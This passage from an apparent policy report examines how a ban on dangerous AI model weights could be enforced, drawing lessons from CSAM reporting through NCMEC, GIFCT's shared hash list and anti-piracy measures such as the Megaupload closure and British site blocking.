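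Rare knowledge is stronger evidence of copying. Zhang and Goldstein describe a dispute over whether Llama3-V was a copy of MiniCPM, a Chinese model. Investigators asked for the modern equivalents of rare characters from ancient oracle bones and treated the answers as evidence. Such a test works only if the original model can answer questions that few others can. It would reveal distillation only if the distilled model had also learned to answer them.

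A fingerprint planted in one model can pass to a student model trained on its output. Sun and colleagues distilled one of their marked models and detected the mark in the student even when only 5% of the training text was about the marked subject. This is good evidence that the student learned from marked text, but the student's developer might have scraped that text from the web without running the marked model.

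## How does enforcement against child sexual abuse material work, and what carries over?

Enforcement against CSAM relies on private companies to find the material, a clearinghouse to sort their reports, and police to investigate. A government could organise enforcement against model weights the same way. But companies find much of the CSAM by recognising pictures that someone has already identified, and that works because of several features of abuse images that most AI models don't share.

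### From an upload to a search warrant

Suppose someone in the United States saves an abuse image that has circulated for years to an online storage account. The storage company compares uploads with a list of known images, using a perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA, and finds a match. The company runs this check voluntarily. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires it to report apparent CSAM offences once it has "actual knowledge" of them, but doesn't require it to search for them. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) explains that a duty to search would probably backfire, because courts could treat the companies as government agents and throw out evidence they found without a warrant.

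The company must then report the image to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, has run since 1998. The company largely decides what to put in the report. Some reports give the account, the time and the internet address, while others give almost nothing. Congress tightened the rules in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024). Companies must now keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, and must also report online enticement and sex trafficking of children. A service with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for knowingly failing to report, and up to $1 million for a repeat offense. The limits for smaller services are $600,000 and $850,000.

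NCMEC works out where the uploader probably was and sends the report to the police there. In the United States, this usually means one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. According to a California State Assembly document, the agency that leads the task force then assigns the report to a local police force. If nobody at the company looked at the image, an officer may need a warrant to open it. To find the uploader, the officer asks the internet provider which customer was using the IP address, then seeks a warrant to search that person's home and devices. The search may uncover much more than the original image. Grossman and colleagues mention a report about a single upload that led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

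### How many reports lead to action

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of the reports. The total for 2023 was 36.2 million, but the fall doesn't mean there was less abuse. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* attributes part of the 2024 decline to companies starting to bundle related incidents into one report.

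NCMEC calls a report a referral if the company supplied enough information for police to act on, and informational if it supplied too little or the picture had gone viral and had already been reported many times. In 2025 NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Referrals were roughly four-fifths of these. The share is approximate because the two counts add up to more than the total number of reports, perhaps since one report can go to several agencies. In 2022 the share was 49%, though bundling makes the years hard to compare.

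Few reports lead to an arrest. Grossman and colleagues give two estimates for reports sent to the task forces, 5% from congressional testimony and 7.6% from an officer they interviewed. They interviewed 66 people in all, including police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and company staff, and found that officers were overwhelmed. A single detective may have to process 2,000 reports a year. Deciding which reports to pursue is an even harder problem, because two reports that each concern one uploaded image can look almost identical when only one would lead officers to a child in danger.

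The number of reports is still rising in some places. Wisconsin's task force received 4,671 reports in 2021 and 19,767 in 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026). In Britain, referrals from the National Crime Agency to police forces rose by 66% in a year, to 20,704 in 2024. The Independent's *Online child sexual abuse cases not being properly investigated by police* (2026) reported that police inspectors had concluded that forces were failing to investigate these cases properly. Examining a suspect's devices took up to two years in some areas, and some investigators had more than 50 cases at once, according to a summary by Safeline, a British charity. More capacity does help. Oregon's task force opened investigations in about 23% of its assigned cases in 2023 and 47% in 2024, even though referrals rose by 45%, according to a document from the Oregon Legislature.

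Hotlines can get pictures removed much faster than police can investigate people. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the material came down in 2.6 days on average. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 451,210 reports that year and acted on 311,610 of them. Action can also mean blocking a web address in Britain or passing the case to police, so the second figure doesn't count removals alone. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Where Our Reports Come From* shows how much depends on trained staff. The charity's analysts found 92% of the cases they acted on through their own searches, while only 15% of the reports from outside sources led to action. After a removal, offenders often move the same collection to another image host, and the analysts have to start again.

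### Do the same conditions hold for model weights?

Seven conditions help this system work. The table uses them to compare abuse images with models that offenders have adapted to produce such images, and with Heron, the imaginary general-purpose model that gives a novice serious help with pathogens.

| Condition | Abuse images | Abuse-image generators | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer can see that the file is illegal | Usually | Not from the weights, but often from the description | No |
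| Nearly every country bans it | Yes | No | No |
| It has no ordinary lawful use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each copy harms a particular person | Yes, if it shows a real child | Sometimes | No |
| The same files keep circulating | Often | Only until someone alters them | Only until someone alters them |
| Services want to help | Many large ones do | Probably | Some might |
| Only a small group wants it | Yes, relatively | Yes, relatively | No |

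Analysts can usually recognise an abuse image by looking at it, but they make mistakes, so NCMEC's staff review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Infinite violations* that investigators increasingly struggle to tell AI-generated images from photographs. Both are illegal in Britain, so the confusion there hampers the search for victims more than it hampers removal. By contrast, only expert testing would reveal that Heron was dangerous. Once an authority had tested and listed Heron, a moderator would not have to judge the danger but would still have to recognise the model.

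International cooperation depends on countries having similar laws. About 77% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025 concerned uploads by users outside the United States, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. If the United States alone had banned Heron, Brazilian police would have no crime to investigate when they received a report that someone in Brazil had a copy.

Few people may lawfully handle abuse images, and Congress had to give legal protection even to NCMEC's contractors and to victims who send in pictures of themselves. A confirmed match is therefore strong evidence of a crime, although some people share such pictures out of outrage or as a joke, and police rarely prosecute them. A match with Heron would reveal much less about its owner, because most people with a copy would have downloaded it for ordinary work. A report would do little to help police find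 the few who wanted a weapon. If the ban exempted security researchers or drug companies, police would also have to check whether each owner qualified.

Victims also help enforce the law, because every new copy of a photograph exposes the child again. One child's pictures have appeared more than 1.4 million times in NCMEC's files over 20 years. Victims made more than 5,700 reports in 2025, and NCMEC's Take It Down service received more than 130,000 requests for help removing explicit pictures taken before the person turned 18. Nobody has the same reason to look for copies of Heron. A copy on a stranger's drive harms no one until its owner misuses it, and the people who might then be hurt don't know beforehand that they will be victims.

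Hash lists work best when the same files circulate for years. More than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were repeats (13.9 million were unique), as were 72% of the videos. Wang and colleagues found that 21% of the model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because companies find many abuse images by looking for known ones, which makes repeats more common in their reports. Still, the share of repeats shows how much of the abuse material a hash list can catch.

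AI weakens this advantage by making new images easy to produce. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% in a year (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). This is still small compared with the 317,101 images and videos it added to its hash list that year (*Annual Report 2025*). Services need classifiers to find new material, and critics of the EU's plan to order such scanning say the technology isn't accurate enough. Leiser and Murray argue in *Rethinking Safety-by-Design and Techno-Solutionism* (2025) that policymakers already rely too heavily on technical fixes for this crime. Altered weights would present a similar problem from the start, because every derivative of Heron is a new file.

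The system also relies heavily on a few willing companies. More than 2,000 have registered to send reports, but only about 300 did so in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. Only 78 use NCMEC's list of 12.1 million hashes. In 2023 Facebook sent 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267, a difference that probably reflects how hard each company looked more than how much abuse material it hosted. When EU law first prohibited voluntary scanning in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% and stayed low until legislators created a temporary exception, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exception was extended twice and then expired.

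American courts have found that companies scan for CSAM mainly because they don't want it on their services. Companies have no such reason to search for a useful general-purpose model. Meta and Google, whose services sent most of the CSAM reports in 2023, both signed the July letter defending open weights. They might still help enforce a ban on one model that had failed a convincing safety test, but a government couldn't assume they would.

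Demand for Heron might shrink after a ban, because most of its users would be businesses and hobbyists who could switch to a lawful model. The remaining users would include some dangerous people but also researchers with a good reason to keep the model, whereas the demand for abuse images was never mixed in this way.

### Models adapted to produce abuse images

The existing system is best suited to models that offenders adapt to produce abuse images, because these models have no ordinary lawful use and model hubs have an obvious reason to remove them. But American law may not cover them. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, argues that federal law bans "visual depictions" of abuse and that model weights probably don't count as visual depictions. The legal definition does include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", so prosecutors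 could argue that it covers a model that reproduces a picture from its training data. That argument would be harder to make about a model that only makes new pictures.

If Gupta is right, an American hub that finds such a generator has no clear duty to report it unless it also finds illegal pictures. Britain's section 72 avoids this problem by banning generators according to their purpose. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 145,000 reports in 2025 of people using AI tools to alter abuse images, and more than 7,000 of people generating or possessing AI-made ones. It has no separate count of the models, so NCMEC's published figures don't show how often companies find these generators.

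To prove that someone adapted a model for abuse, investigators need evidence from outside the weights. If the suspect did the fine-tuning, the same computer may hold the training pictures, their captions and the training program's records, with dates that connect them to the finished model. If the suspect downloaded a model someone else adapted, those files will be missing. Investigators would then look at how the seller described the model, what the suspect asked for, and which pictures the suspect made with it. Gupta recommends that search warrants explicitly cover models and weights, so that investigators can examine them along with the pictures.

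Investigators can also compare a suspect model with the ordinary model it was made from, which a fingerprint may identify. If an authorised examiner gives both models the same prompts and only the altered one readily produces abuse images, the alteration is probably responsible. This doesn't prove that the maker intended it, because fine-tuning on adult pornography might have a similar effect by accident. The training images or the maker's messages would be better evidence of intent.

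Once investigators confirm that a file is an abuse-image generator, they can add its hash to a list for model hubs, but the hubs would still need fingerprints to catch altered copies.

### Abuse images in ordinary training data

A general image model may unintentionally learn from abuse images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding at least 1,679 such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. The German nonprofit LAION had built the dataset from nearly 6 billion web links to captioned pictures, so the known abuse images made up about one entry in 3.5 million. The researchers could find some of them with PhotoDNA because the linked files were ordinary pictures.

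LAION withdrew the dataset, then released a cleaned version in August 2024 with more than 2,000 suspect links removed. Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. The same month, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, saying it was retiring old models. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and a mirror soon appeared on the same site.

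Gupta argues that such weights may contain hidden copies of the abuse images, since image models can sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. This happens mostly with pictures that appear many times in the training data, so most of the 1,679 images probably left no recoverable copy. Checking would be hard because recovering a copy would mean producing an illegal image. If the law treated every model trained on LAION-5B as CSAM, many people who use Stable Diffusion for ordinary pictures would become criminals, but section 72's purpose test would not cover the original model.

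A ban based on training data could also miss dangerous models. Gupta gives the example of a model trained only on synthetic abuse images generated by another model. It might produce the same kind of images even though its training data included no photographs of real abuse, and a purpose test would cover it.

Companies can use the existing hash lists more effectively before training, when they can find abuse images in the data and remove them. In 2025 NCMEC received 1.1 million reports of such images in AI training data from Amazon AI Services and more than 12,000 from other sources. A model trained without these images can still produce abuse images by combining what it learned from lawful pictures, so developers also have to test the finished model.

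NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that "zero" of Amazon's reports were actionable, because none identified a suspect or a location (The Washington Times, 2026). NCMEC says Amazon's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

### A clearinghouse for prohibited models

A government that banned Heron could copy the way companies and police work together on CSAM. Model hubs would report suspected copies to a clearinghouse, whose experts would run fingerprint tests and send confirmed cases to police in the right country. To avoid large numbers of useless reports like Amazon's, the law could require each report to include the file's hash, the reason for suspicion, and the account and time of the upload. The hub would also have to preserve the file while police decided whether to investigate.

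The number of files on hubs would be manageable, even for a hub with 2 million models, since the CyberTipline receives about that many files every 12 days. But if companies also searched private storage, a popular model could lead to far more reports than police could investigate, and most would concern people who had downloaded it for ordinary reasons.

MacCarthy is right that a ban can be worthwhile even if some people break it. One task-force officer estimated that 3.8% of the CyberTipline reports in his state in 2022 led police to rescue a child or help one who was facing sexual blackmail. But that success depends on companies recognising a known picture easily and being almost certain that it is illegal. They could be similarly confident about an abuse-image generator once investigators had confirmed its purpose, but they would still struggle to recognise altered copies. Copies of Heron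 would be just as hard to recognise, and companies would learn little from a match about whether the owner was dangerous. A clearinghouse would help police use what the hubs found, but the hubs would still need a reliable way to detect prohibited models.

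## Who would keep the list of prohibited models?

A national agency whose decisions people can challenge in court would probably be the best keeper of a list of prohibited models, provided that independent laboratories do the testing. No government keeps such a list yet. But companies already use shared lists of prohibited pictures and videos, and the organisations that run them have had to decide who may add an entry, who checks it and how to correct a mistake.

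NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) keep lists of CSAM. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up in 2017, keeps a list of terrorist and violent extremist material. At the end of 2025, GIFCT had 39 member companies and its list contained about 2.4 million hashes, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

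| List | Who adds entries | Review before listing | Outside checks | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Its own staff | At least three reviews | Audit of every item in 2023 | 12.1 million hashes |
| IWF | Its own analysts and assessors | A person grades each item, then a second team checks | Periodic inspections of a sample | 317,101 items added in 2025 |
| GIFCT | GIFCT and its member companies | The submitting company applies GIFCT's criteria | Reviews of criteria and human rights | 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items |

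### Lists of abuse images and intimate pictures

NCMEC's list has passed the most thorough outside check. In late 2023, moderators from Concentrix, a company that reviews online content for other businesses, examined all 538,922 distinct images and videos then on the list, judging each one twice. Concentrix (2024) reported 59 problems, about 1 in 9,100. Fifty-five items, including five cartoons, didn't meet the federal definition of child pornography. Two files were damaged, and in two others the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

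That is a very low error rate, but the audit was quick. Nine moderators made more than a million judgements in eight weeks while spending about half their time on the task, or roughly five seconds per judgement. NCMEC had trained them, and they used its review system. The list may have grown a great deal since, but the 12.1 million in the table isn't directly comparable because one picture can have several hashes.

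The IWF relies on inspections. In 2022 a panel led by Sir Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge, sampled its decisions and watched staff at work. According to IWF's *Inspection Report 2022* (2022), quality checkers intervened in 8% to 10% of decisions, mostly over technical points. Staff make these corrections during review, so the rate doesn't measure errors in the finished list, and the panel gave no figure for those.

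The panel also found that nobody had ever appealed against a removal order. The IWF may make few mistakes, but anyone whose picture it wrongly classed as CSAM has a strong reason to stay quiet. Its best-known mistake came to light because it affected so many people. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that in 2008 the IWF blacklisted the cover of the Scorpions' album *Virgin Killer*. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users temporarily lost the ability to edit Wikipedia.

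StopNCII, a British service, lets adults add hashes of intimate pictures of themselves to its list. Software on the person's device computes the hash, so the picture never leaves the device, and participating companies check any match against their own rules. NCMEC's Take It Down, which works the same way for pictures of minors, received more than 166,000 hashes in 2024, according to Integrity Institute's *Protecting Kids From Abuse*. Nobody reviews these entries in advance, because the person in the picture knows best whether they agreed to share it. The nearest equivalent for models would be a company submitting hashes of its own stolen weights.

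### How GIFCT's list grew

GIFCT's list began under political pressure. Social media companies had hesitated to build a shared database, and one technology officer, whom Douek quotes, feared that governments "would all come knocking". After terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, EU legislators threatened to regulate companies that did not act voluntarily, and the companies announced a shared database in December 2016.

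Because countries didn't agree on what terrorism was, the founders accepted only pictures and videos from organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. In practice, nearly all of this material related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar groups.

GIFCT first widened its list after a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 and livestreamed the shooting. The killer wasn't on the UN list, so GIFCT created a separate category for the footage. The next month it adopted a procedure for doing the same after future attacks. By the end of 2025 it had opened its list to footage from 13 attacks, including shootings at a synagogue in Germany, a supermarket in Buffalo and a school in Iowa.

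The next change concerned written manifestos. The Christchurch killer had published one, and the man who murdered 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso later that year cited it as an inspiration. GIFCT (2021) explained that its list could include the Christchurch video but not the manifesto, because the author did not belong to a UN-listed group and the database did not accept PDFs. In July 2021 GIFCT decided to add attackers' manifestos and the branded publications of terrorist groups. It also planned to include web addresses that Tech Against Terrorism had flagged as leading to terrorist content.

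GIFCT then stopped tying the list to any single government's or institution's designations. A picture can now qualify if, for example, it threatens, glorifies or recruits for an attack. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which GIFCT had hired to assess its effect on human rights, had asked for part of this change. BSR warned that a list focused on Islamist groups could perpetuate discrimination against Muslims. Its *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) recommended criteria based on behaviour instead of group membership, with definitions narrow enough to exclude merely offensive speech.

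The list has not grown rapidly under the wider criteria. It held about 320,000 distinct items in July 2021, 408,000 at the end of 2024, and about the same number a year later. Only about 200 of those items are texts. There are many more hashes than items because a single picture or video can have many hashes. Nearly 120,000 hashes come from material about the killing of one man in Udaipur, India.

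The vaguest category, glorifying terrorism, is a better reason for concern because it accounts for about three-quarters of the hashes with a behaviour label. The share was similar in 2021, but at that time the material also had to come from a UN-listed organisation.

### Content cartels and missing evidence

Douek calls arrangements like GIFCT "content cartels", meaning agreements between platforms to remove material without adequate oversight. A shared list can spread one company's mistake to many others, and the person affected may not be able to find out which company made the mistake. Sharing a list can also make a disputed judgement look like a technical fact. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes, and nobody outside GIFCT could tell whether any were hashes of news reports that used clips of the attack video.

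Douek also saw benefits in joining GIFCT. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one Polish man ran alone, had become popular with Islamic State supporters. The owner could have removed everything in Arabic, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic way to deal with the propaganda.

Human rights groups were more hostile. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2020) published two letters it had signed with organisations including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The signatories feared that governments would use GIFCT to remove lawful speech without going to court, and that companies would destroy evidence of war crimes. They refused to join GIFCT's advisory committee and asked for an independent audit of the hashed material.

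There is good evidence that platforms have deleted such material. YouTube removed more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, which preserves records of abuses in Syria. But companies also moderate content with their own software and staff, and outsiders can't tell whether GIFCT's list contributed to those removals. The case therefore supports the demand for an audit more than the claim that the shared list causes too many removals.

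GIFCT has changed in response. It published a human rights policy, took over management of the database from the member companies in 2022, and now reports each year on what the database contains. Governments cannot add hashes themselves. GIFCT (2025) describes a 2024 review in which researchers from START, an American terrorism research centre, examined the database's criteria and how companies use it. In late 2025 the members elected Discord and Twitch to a board that had consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube.

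GIFCT still appears to have no item-by-item audit like NCMEC's. Such an audit would be hard to arrange, because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture and companies delete many of the originals to comply with privacy law. Members have commented on only about 2% of the hashes. They nearly always agreed with the entry, but they chose which hashes to comment on, so their agreement doesn't measure the list's error rate.

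### What a model entry would need

Anyone with relevant evidence, including hubs, researchers and foreign governments, should be able to nominate a model for the list. The list's keeper should publish who nominated each model, much as BSR proposed labelling any GIFCT entry that a government had recommended.

A nominated model should be tested, which would take far longer than looking at a picture. For Heron, the imaginary model that helps novices make pathogens, one laboratory would run the kind of trial with novices that a court would want to see, and a second would repeat it without seeing the first result. This could take weeks, and people can copy the weights within minutes, so the keeper of the list would need the power to list a model provisionally for a short, fixed period.

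A model list might have only a few dozen entries, but each could affect far more people than an entry on NCMEC's list. If NCMEC lists a picture by mistake, companies may remove copies of it, but wrongly listing Heron under a rule that covered its descendants could make thousands of lawful projects illegal at once. An error rate of 1 in 9,100 means little for a list this short, and reviewing every entry carefully would be a better safeguard.

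Appeals would also be common. Heron's developer would have money and a reputation at stake and no reason to hide. It could argue that the test was faulty, and companies that had fine-tuned Heron could ask for exemptions. The court would need someone to test the model again, so the keeper would have to preserve the exact weights in a secure archive. GIFCT's experience shows how hard it is to check an entry once the original is gone.

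Entries should expire unless the keeper renews them. The case for banning a model can weaken over time, unlike the case for banning a picture of child abuse. If lawful models reach the same ability two years later, keeping Heron on the list would burden its users without denying much to an attacker. The same could be true if better vaccines or DNA screening made Heron's help less dangerous. Having to renew entries every year or two would force the keeper to consider such changes, though the keeper might conclude that the lawful models should be on the list too.

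### Should the list be public?

NCMEC and GIFCT share their hashes only with companies and other approved organisations. This secrecy causes few problems for CSAM because people can usually recognise an illegal picture without consulting a list. But Heron's users would need a public list to know which models were banned.

A public list would also reveal which models are most dangerous. Someone looking for help with a pathogen would learn that government testers had found Heron useful, which they might not have been able to establish alone. The keeper could reduce this risk by publishing the model's name, the hashes of its official files and a general reason for the ban, and withholding the test questions and detailed results. For a widely used model, such an entry would add little to what news outlets had already reported.

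By contrast, the list of models that offenders have adapted to produce abuse images should not be public, because the names would help other offenders find them and few people could have an innocent reason to possess one. The keeper could share those hashes only with model hubs and police, as with hashes of abuse images, and the law could protect people who have such a model unknowingly, as Britain's section 72 does.

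### An agency, an industry body or a treaty body?

An industry body could start soonest. Hubs and developers have the necessary engineers, and GIFCT's members already include Anthropic and GitHub. But companies that sell access to closed models would be judging open-weight competitors that undercut them. BSR reported concern that a few large companies supplied most of GIFCT's hashes and could spread their standards to everyone else. Membership is also voluntary, and X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025. An industry list would work better for abuse-image generators, which no reputable company wants to host, than for Heron.

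A national agency could compel developers to hand over models for testing, and a court could overrule its decisions. But the agency would be vulnerable to political pressure. Diplomacy delayed the American blacklisting of DeepSeek, and a government could as easily list a model to gain leverage in a trade dispute. The agency's decisions would also have no force abroad.

A treaty body could reach hubs in several countries, as MacCarthy's proposed agreement with China would require, but it would probably be slow. In GIFCT's early years, the UN list gave the companies an international standard, but it covered only groups that governments had agreed to condemn and left out the Christchurch killer. Powerful countries might likewise protect their own developers and agree to prohibit only models from elsewhere.

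National agencies could avoid some of these problems by sharing test results while making their own decisions. A country might list a foreign model only after a laboratory in a second country had confirmed the result. Apple planned a similar safeguard for abuse-image hashes, each of which had to come from organisations in two jurisdictions.

### Would the list spread to other models?

Opponents of shared lists often warn of scope creep, the gradual use of a tool beyond its original purpose, and some has already happened. Companies used hash lists for CSAM and later adopted the method for terrorist content, and GIFCT widened its criteria several times. According to Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), companies are now beginning to share web addresses and usernames as well as hashes, and some banks want to contribute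 information about fraud.

Other warnings have not come true so far. In 2020 Douek described proposals for similar databases of deepfakes and for wider sharing of information about hate speech, but by the end of 2025 GIFCT's labels covered neither. NCMEC's list has kept to a definition in federal law, and the 2023 audit made the list slightly narrower by removing the five cartoons. No such law limited GIFCT's list, and its members could widen the criteria by agreement. This comparison involves only two lists, but it suggests that a legislature should write the criteria for prohibited models into the statute.

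A list of dangerous models could still expand. The House chairmen's report on Chinese models already treats their origin as a security concern, so officials might propose listing any foreign model whose developer refuses a test. An American company could keep nominating a cheaper rival while nobody nominated its own products. Publishers might ask hubs to use the same scanning system against models trained on pirated books. No capability list exists, so no government has used one in these ways, but the people who would ask for such uses already have reasons to.

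A narrow statute would prevent the keeper from listing a model because of its price or alleged copyright infringement, but it wouldn't stop officials from testing only the models they disliked. The law could require the keeper to give the same test to every widely used model of similar ability, wherever it came from, and to list every one that exceeded the limit. A government that wanted to ban Kimi K3 because of its score on a pathogen test would then also have to ban any American open-weight model that scored as high.

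## What did enforcement against piracy achieve?

Enforcement against piracy led some casual users to pay, especially when it removed the files or blocked many sites at once. It never kept popular films and songs from people determined to get them for free. Copyright owners can tolerate this because each remaining pirate costs them only a little money, but it is more worrying for a government that wants to keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands.

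### Closing the services

Napster launched in 1999 and let people copy songs from one another's computers. It kept a central index of who had which song, so American courts could order it to block infringing songs, and it closed the service in 2001. Grokster, a later rival, kept no such index. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that companies like Grokster could still be liable if they encouraged users to infringe, and Grokster closed too. By then many people had moved to BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another and no company has to store it. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster's launch, though piracy may not explain the whole decline.

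The best evidence about a closure comes from Megaupload, a file-hosting site that at one point carried 4% of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US government shut it down and seized its servers, which held 25 petabytes of files, many of them pirated films. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries before and after the closure. Every country lost the site at the same time, so none could serve as a control. But nearly 17% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister streaming site in the month before the closure, compared with less than 2% of Americans. If the closure pushed pirates towards paid services, sales should have risen most where the site had been most popular.

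After Megaupload was shut down, weekly digital film sales rose by a further 2.5% to 3.3% for each extra percentage point of a country's internet users who had visited its sites. Across the 12 countries studied, the closure raised two studios' digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over 18 weeks. Danaher and Smith found no such pattern in the same months a year later, so the season probably doesn't explain the rise.

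However, few of the sites' users switched to buying or renting films. The sites had about 24 million visitors in those countries in December 2011, and closing them led to roughly 53,000 to 66,000 extra purchases and rentals a week, or about one for every 400 visitors. The true number is higher because the data cover only three studios and leave out DVDs and cinemas. Sales figures can't show how many of the other users stopped watching pirated films and how many found another site. Danaher and Smith also couldn't tell whether the effect lasted beyond 18 weeks.

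### Suing and warning users

From 2003 the American record industry sued thousands of people for sharing songs. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) summarises research which found that the lawsuits reduced sharing but left most songs available. Under France's HADOPI law, people received two warnings and faced penalties, such as losing their internet access, if caught a third time. Digital music sales rose by about 25%. But a study of similar laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue.

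Sweden's experience suggests that deterrence lasts only as long as people expect enforcement. In 2009 a new law, IPRED, made it easier for copyright owners to take pirates to court. Music sales rose by 36% for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement slackened.

These measures worked because copyright owners could see who was sharing. A file-sharing network reveals users' internet addresses to one another, and an internet provider can match an address to a customer. But someone who downloads a model once and runs it offline gives no further sign of having it. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) makes the same point about people who run AI models on their own computers to copy or imitate protected works.

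### Takedown notices and automatic matching

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) gives websites a reason to cooperate with copyright owners. Under its *notice and takedown* rule, a host isn't liable for infringing files that users upload if it follows the Act's procedures, which include removing a file promptly after a valid complaint. GitHub, which hosts software projects, describes this protection as important to the company (*DMCA Takedown Policy*). An uploader who thinks the complaint is wrong can send a counter-notice, and GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the complainant sues (*Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*).

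Removing pirated copies can raise sales even though new copies keep appearing. One study followed books whose publishers hired a company to find pirated copies, get websites to delete them and get search engines to drop the links. Sales of those books rose by 15%.

GitHub removed 20,517 projects over copyright complaints in 2023, up from 8,268 in 2015, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024). The total number of projects on the site grew much faster, so the share removed fell from about 1 in 4,800 to fewer than 1 in 19,000.

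The takedown system is easy to abuse because a host takes a risk if it ignores a notice but loses little if it obeys a false one. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit filed in Florida in November 2026 by a publisher of photo books about dog breeds. The publisher alleges that a rival hired a contractor to get its Facebook and Instagram pages banned, and that the contractor sent Meta false takedown notices in the publisher's own name. The contractor then allegedly offered to withdraw the notices and identify the client if the publisher took its pages down for 30 hours, so that the contractor could collect the fee. A developer could attack a competitor's model in the same way if hubs had to remove any model reported as a copy of a prohibited one. Requiring a fingerprint match with every complaint would make this harder.

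YouTube relies more on its own matching system, Content ID, which compares each upload with recordings that copyright owners have supplied. It produces more than a billion claims a year. Uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of them, which is still several million. Owners usually leave a matching video online and take the advertising revenue. That compromise would not be available to a government that wanted nobody to have a model.

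### Blocking one site or many

Under court orders, Britain's six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, blocked their customers' access to one large piracy site in 2012, 19 more in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The sites stayed online, and people with some technical skill could still reach them, as the Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy* points out.

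Danaher and colleagues studied all three rounds with data from a company that pays volunteers to let it record their browsing. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people. Everyone faced the same block, so the researchers compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. If the heavy users changed their habits more, the block was probably the cause.

Visits to the 53 sites fell by 88%. For each monthly visit a user had made to those sites before the block, their use of paid streaming services rose by a further 1.0% to 1.7%. Affected users' overall use of paid services rose by 7% to 12%, and some appear to have taken out new subscriptions. Affected users also visited unblocked piracy sites less, but that decline had begun before the block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about its size. The 2013 round had a similar effect on paid services,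 but it also led some users to VPNs, which can get around a block.

The 2012 block affected only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in Britain, and produced no lasting rise in the use of paid services. The site's users turned to other piracy sites and to VPNs. Among the heaviest users, average monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from 231 to 12, while visits to other BitTorrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Combined visits fell sharply, but they don't measure how much people were still downloading, because someone can download many films in one visit.

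Danaher and colleagues think the number of sites explains the difference. Most people who lose one site already know another, but someone who loses dozens has to find a new one, learn how to use it and risk picking up malware, so a subscription starts to look worth the money. This is plausible, but the paid services had also changed. Netflix reached Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost The Pirate Bay that May had less to switch to than people who lost 53 sites two years later.

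The table compares these results with others that Danaher and colleagues collected.

| Measure | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suing users | US record industry | Less sharing, but most songs still available |
| Warnings, then penalties | France | About 25% more digital music sales |
| Easier lawsuits | Sweden | 36% more music sales, for six months |
| Closing a site that stored files | Megaupload | 6.5% to 8.5% more digital film revenue |
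| Closing a site that only linked to files | Kino.to, Germany | No more legal viewing, and new link sites |
| Removing and delisting copies | Pirated books | 15% more sales |
| Blocking one site | The Pirate Bay, Netherlands and Britain | No lasting benefit |
| Blocking many sites | Britain, 2014 | 7% to 12% more use of paid streaming |

The Megaupload and Kino.to cases suggest that a ban on weights would achieve more by removing files from the hubs that store them than by removing links to them. The British results suggest that all the large hubs would have to act together. If Hugging Face alone removed Heron, the imaginary model that helps novices make pathogens, most users would download it from another hub they knew.

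### *Cox v. Sony* and internet providers

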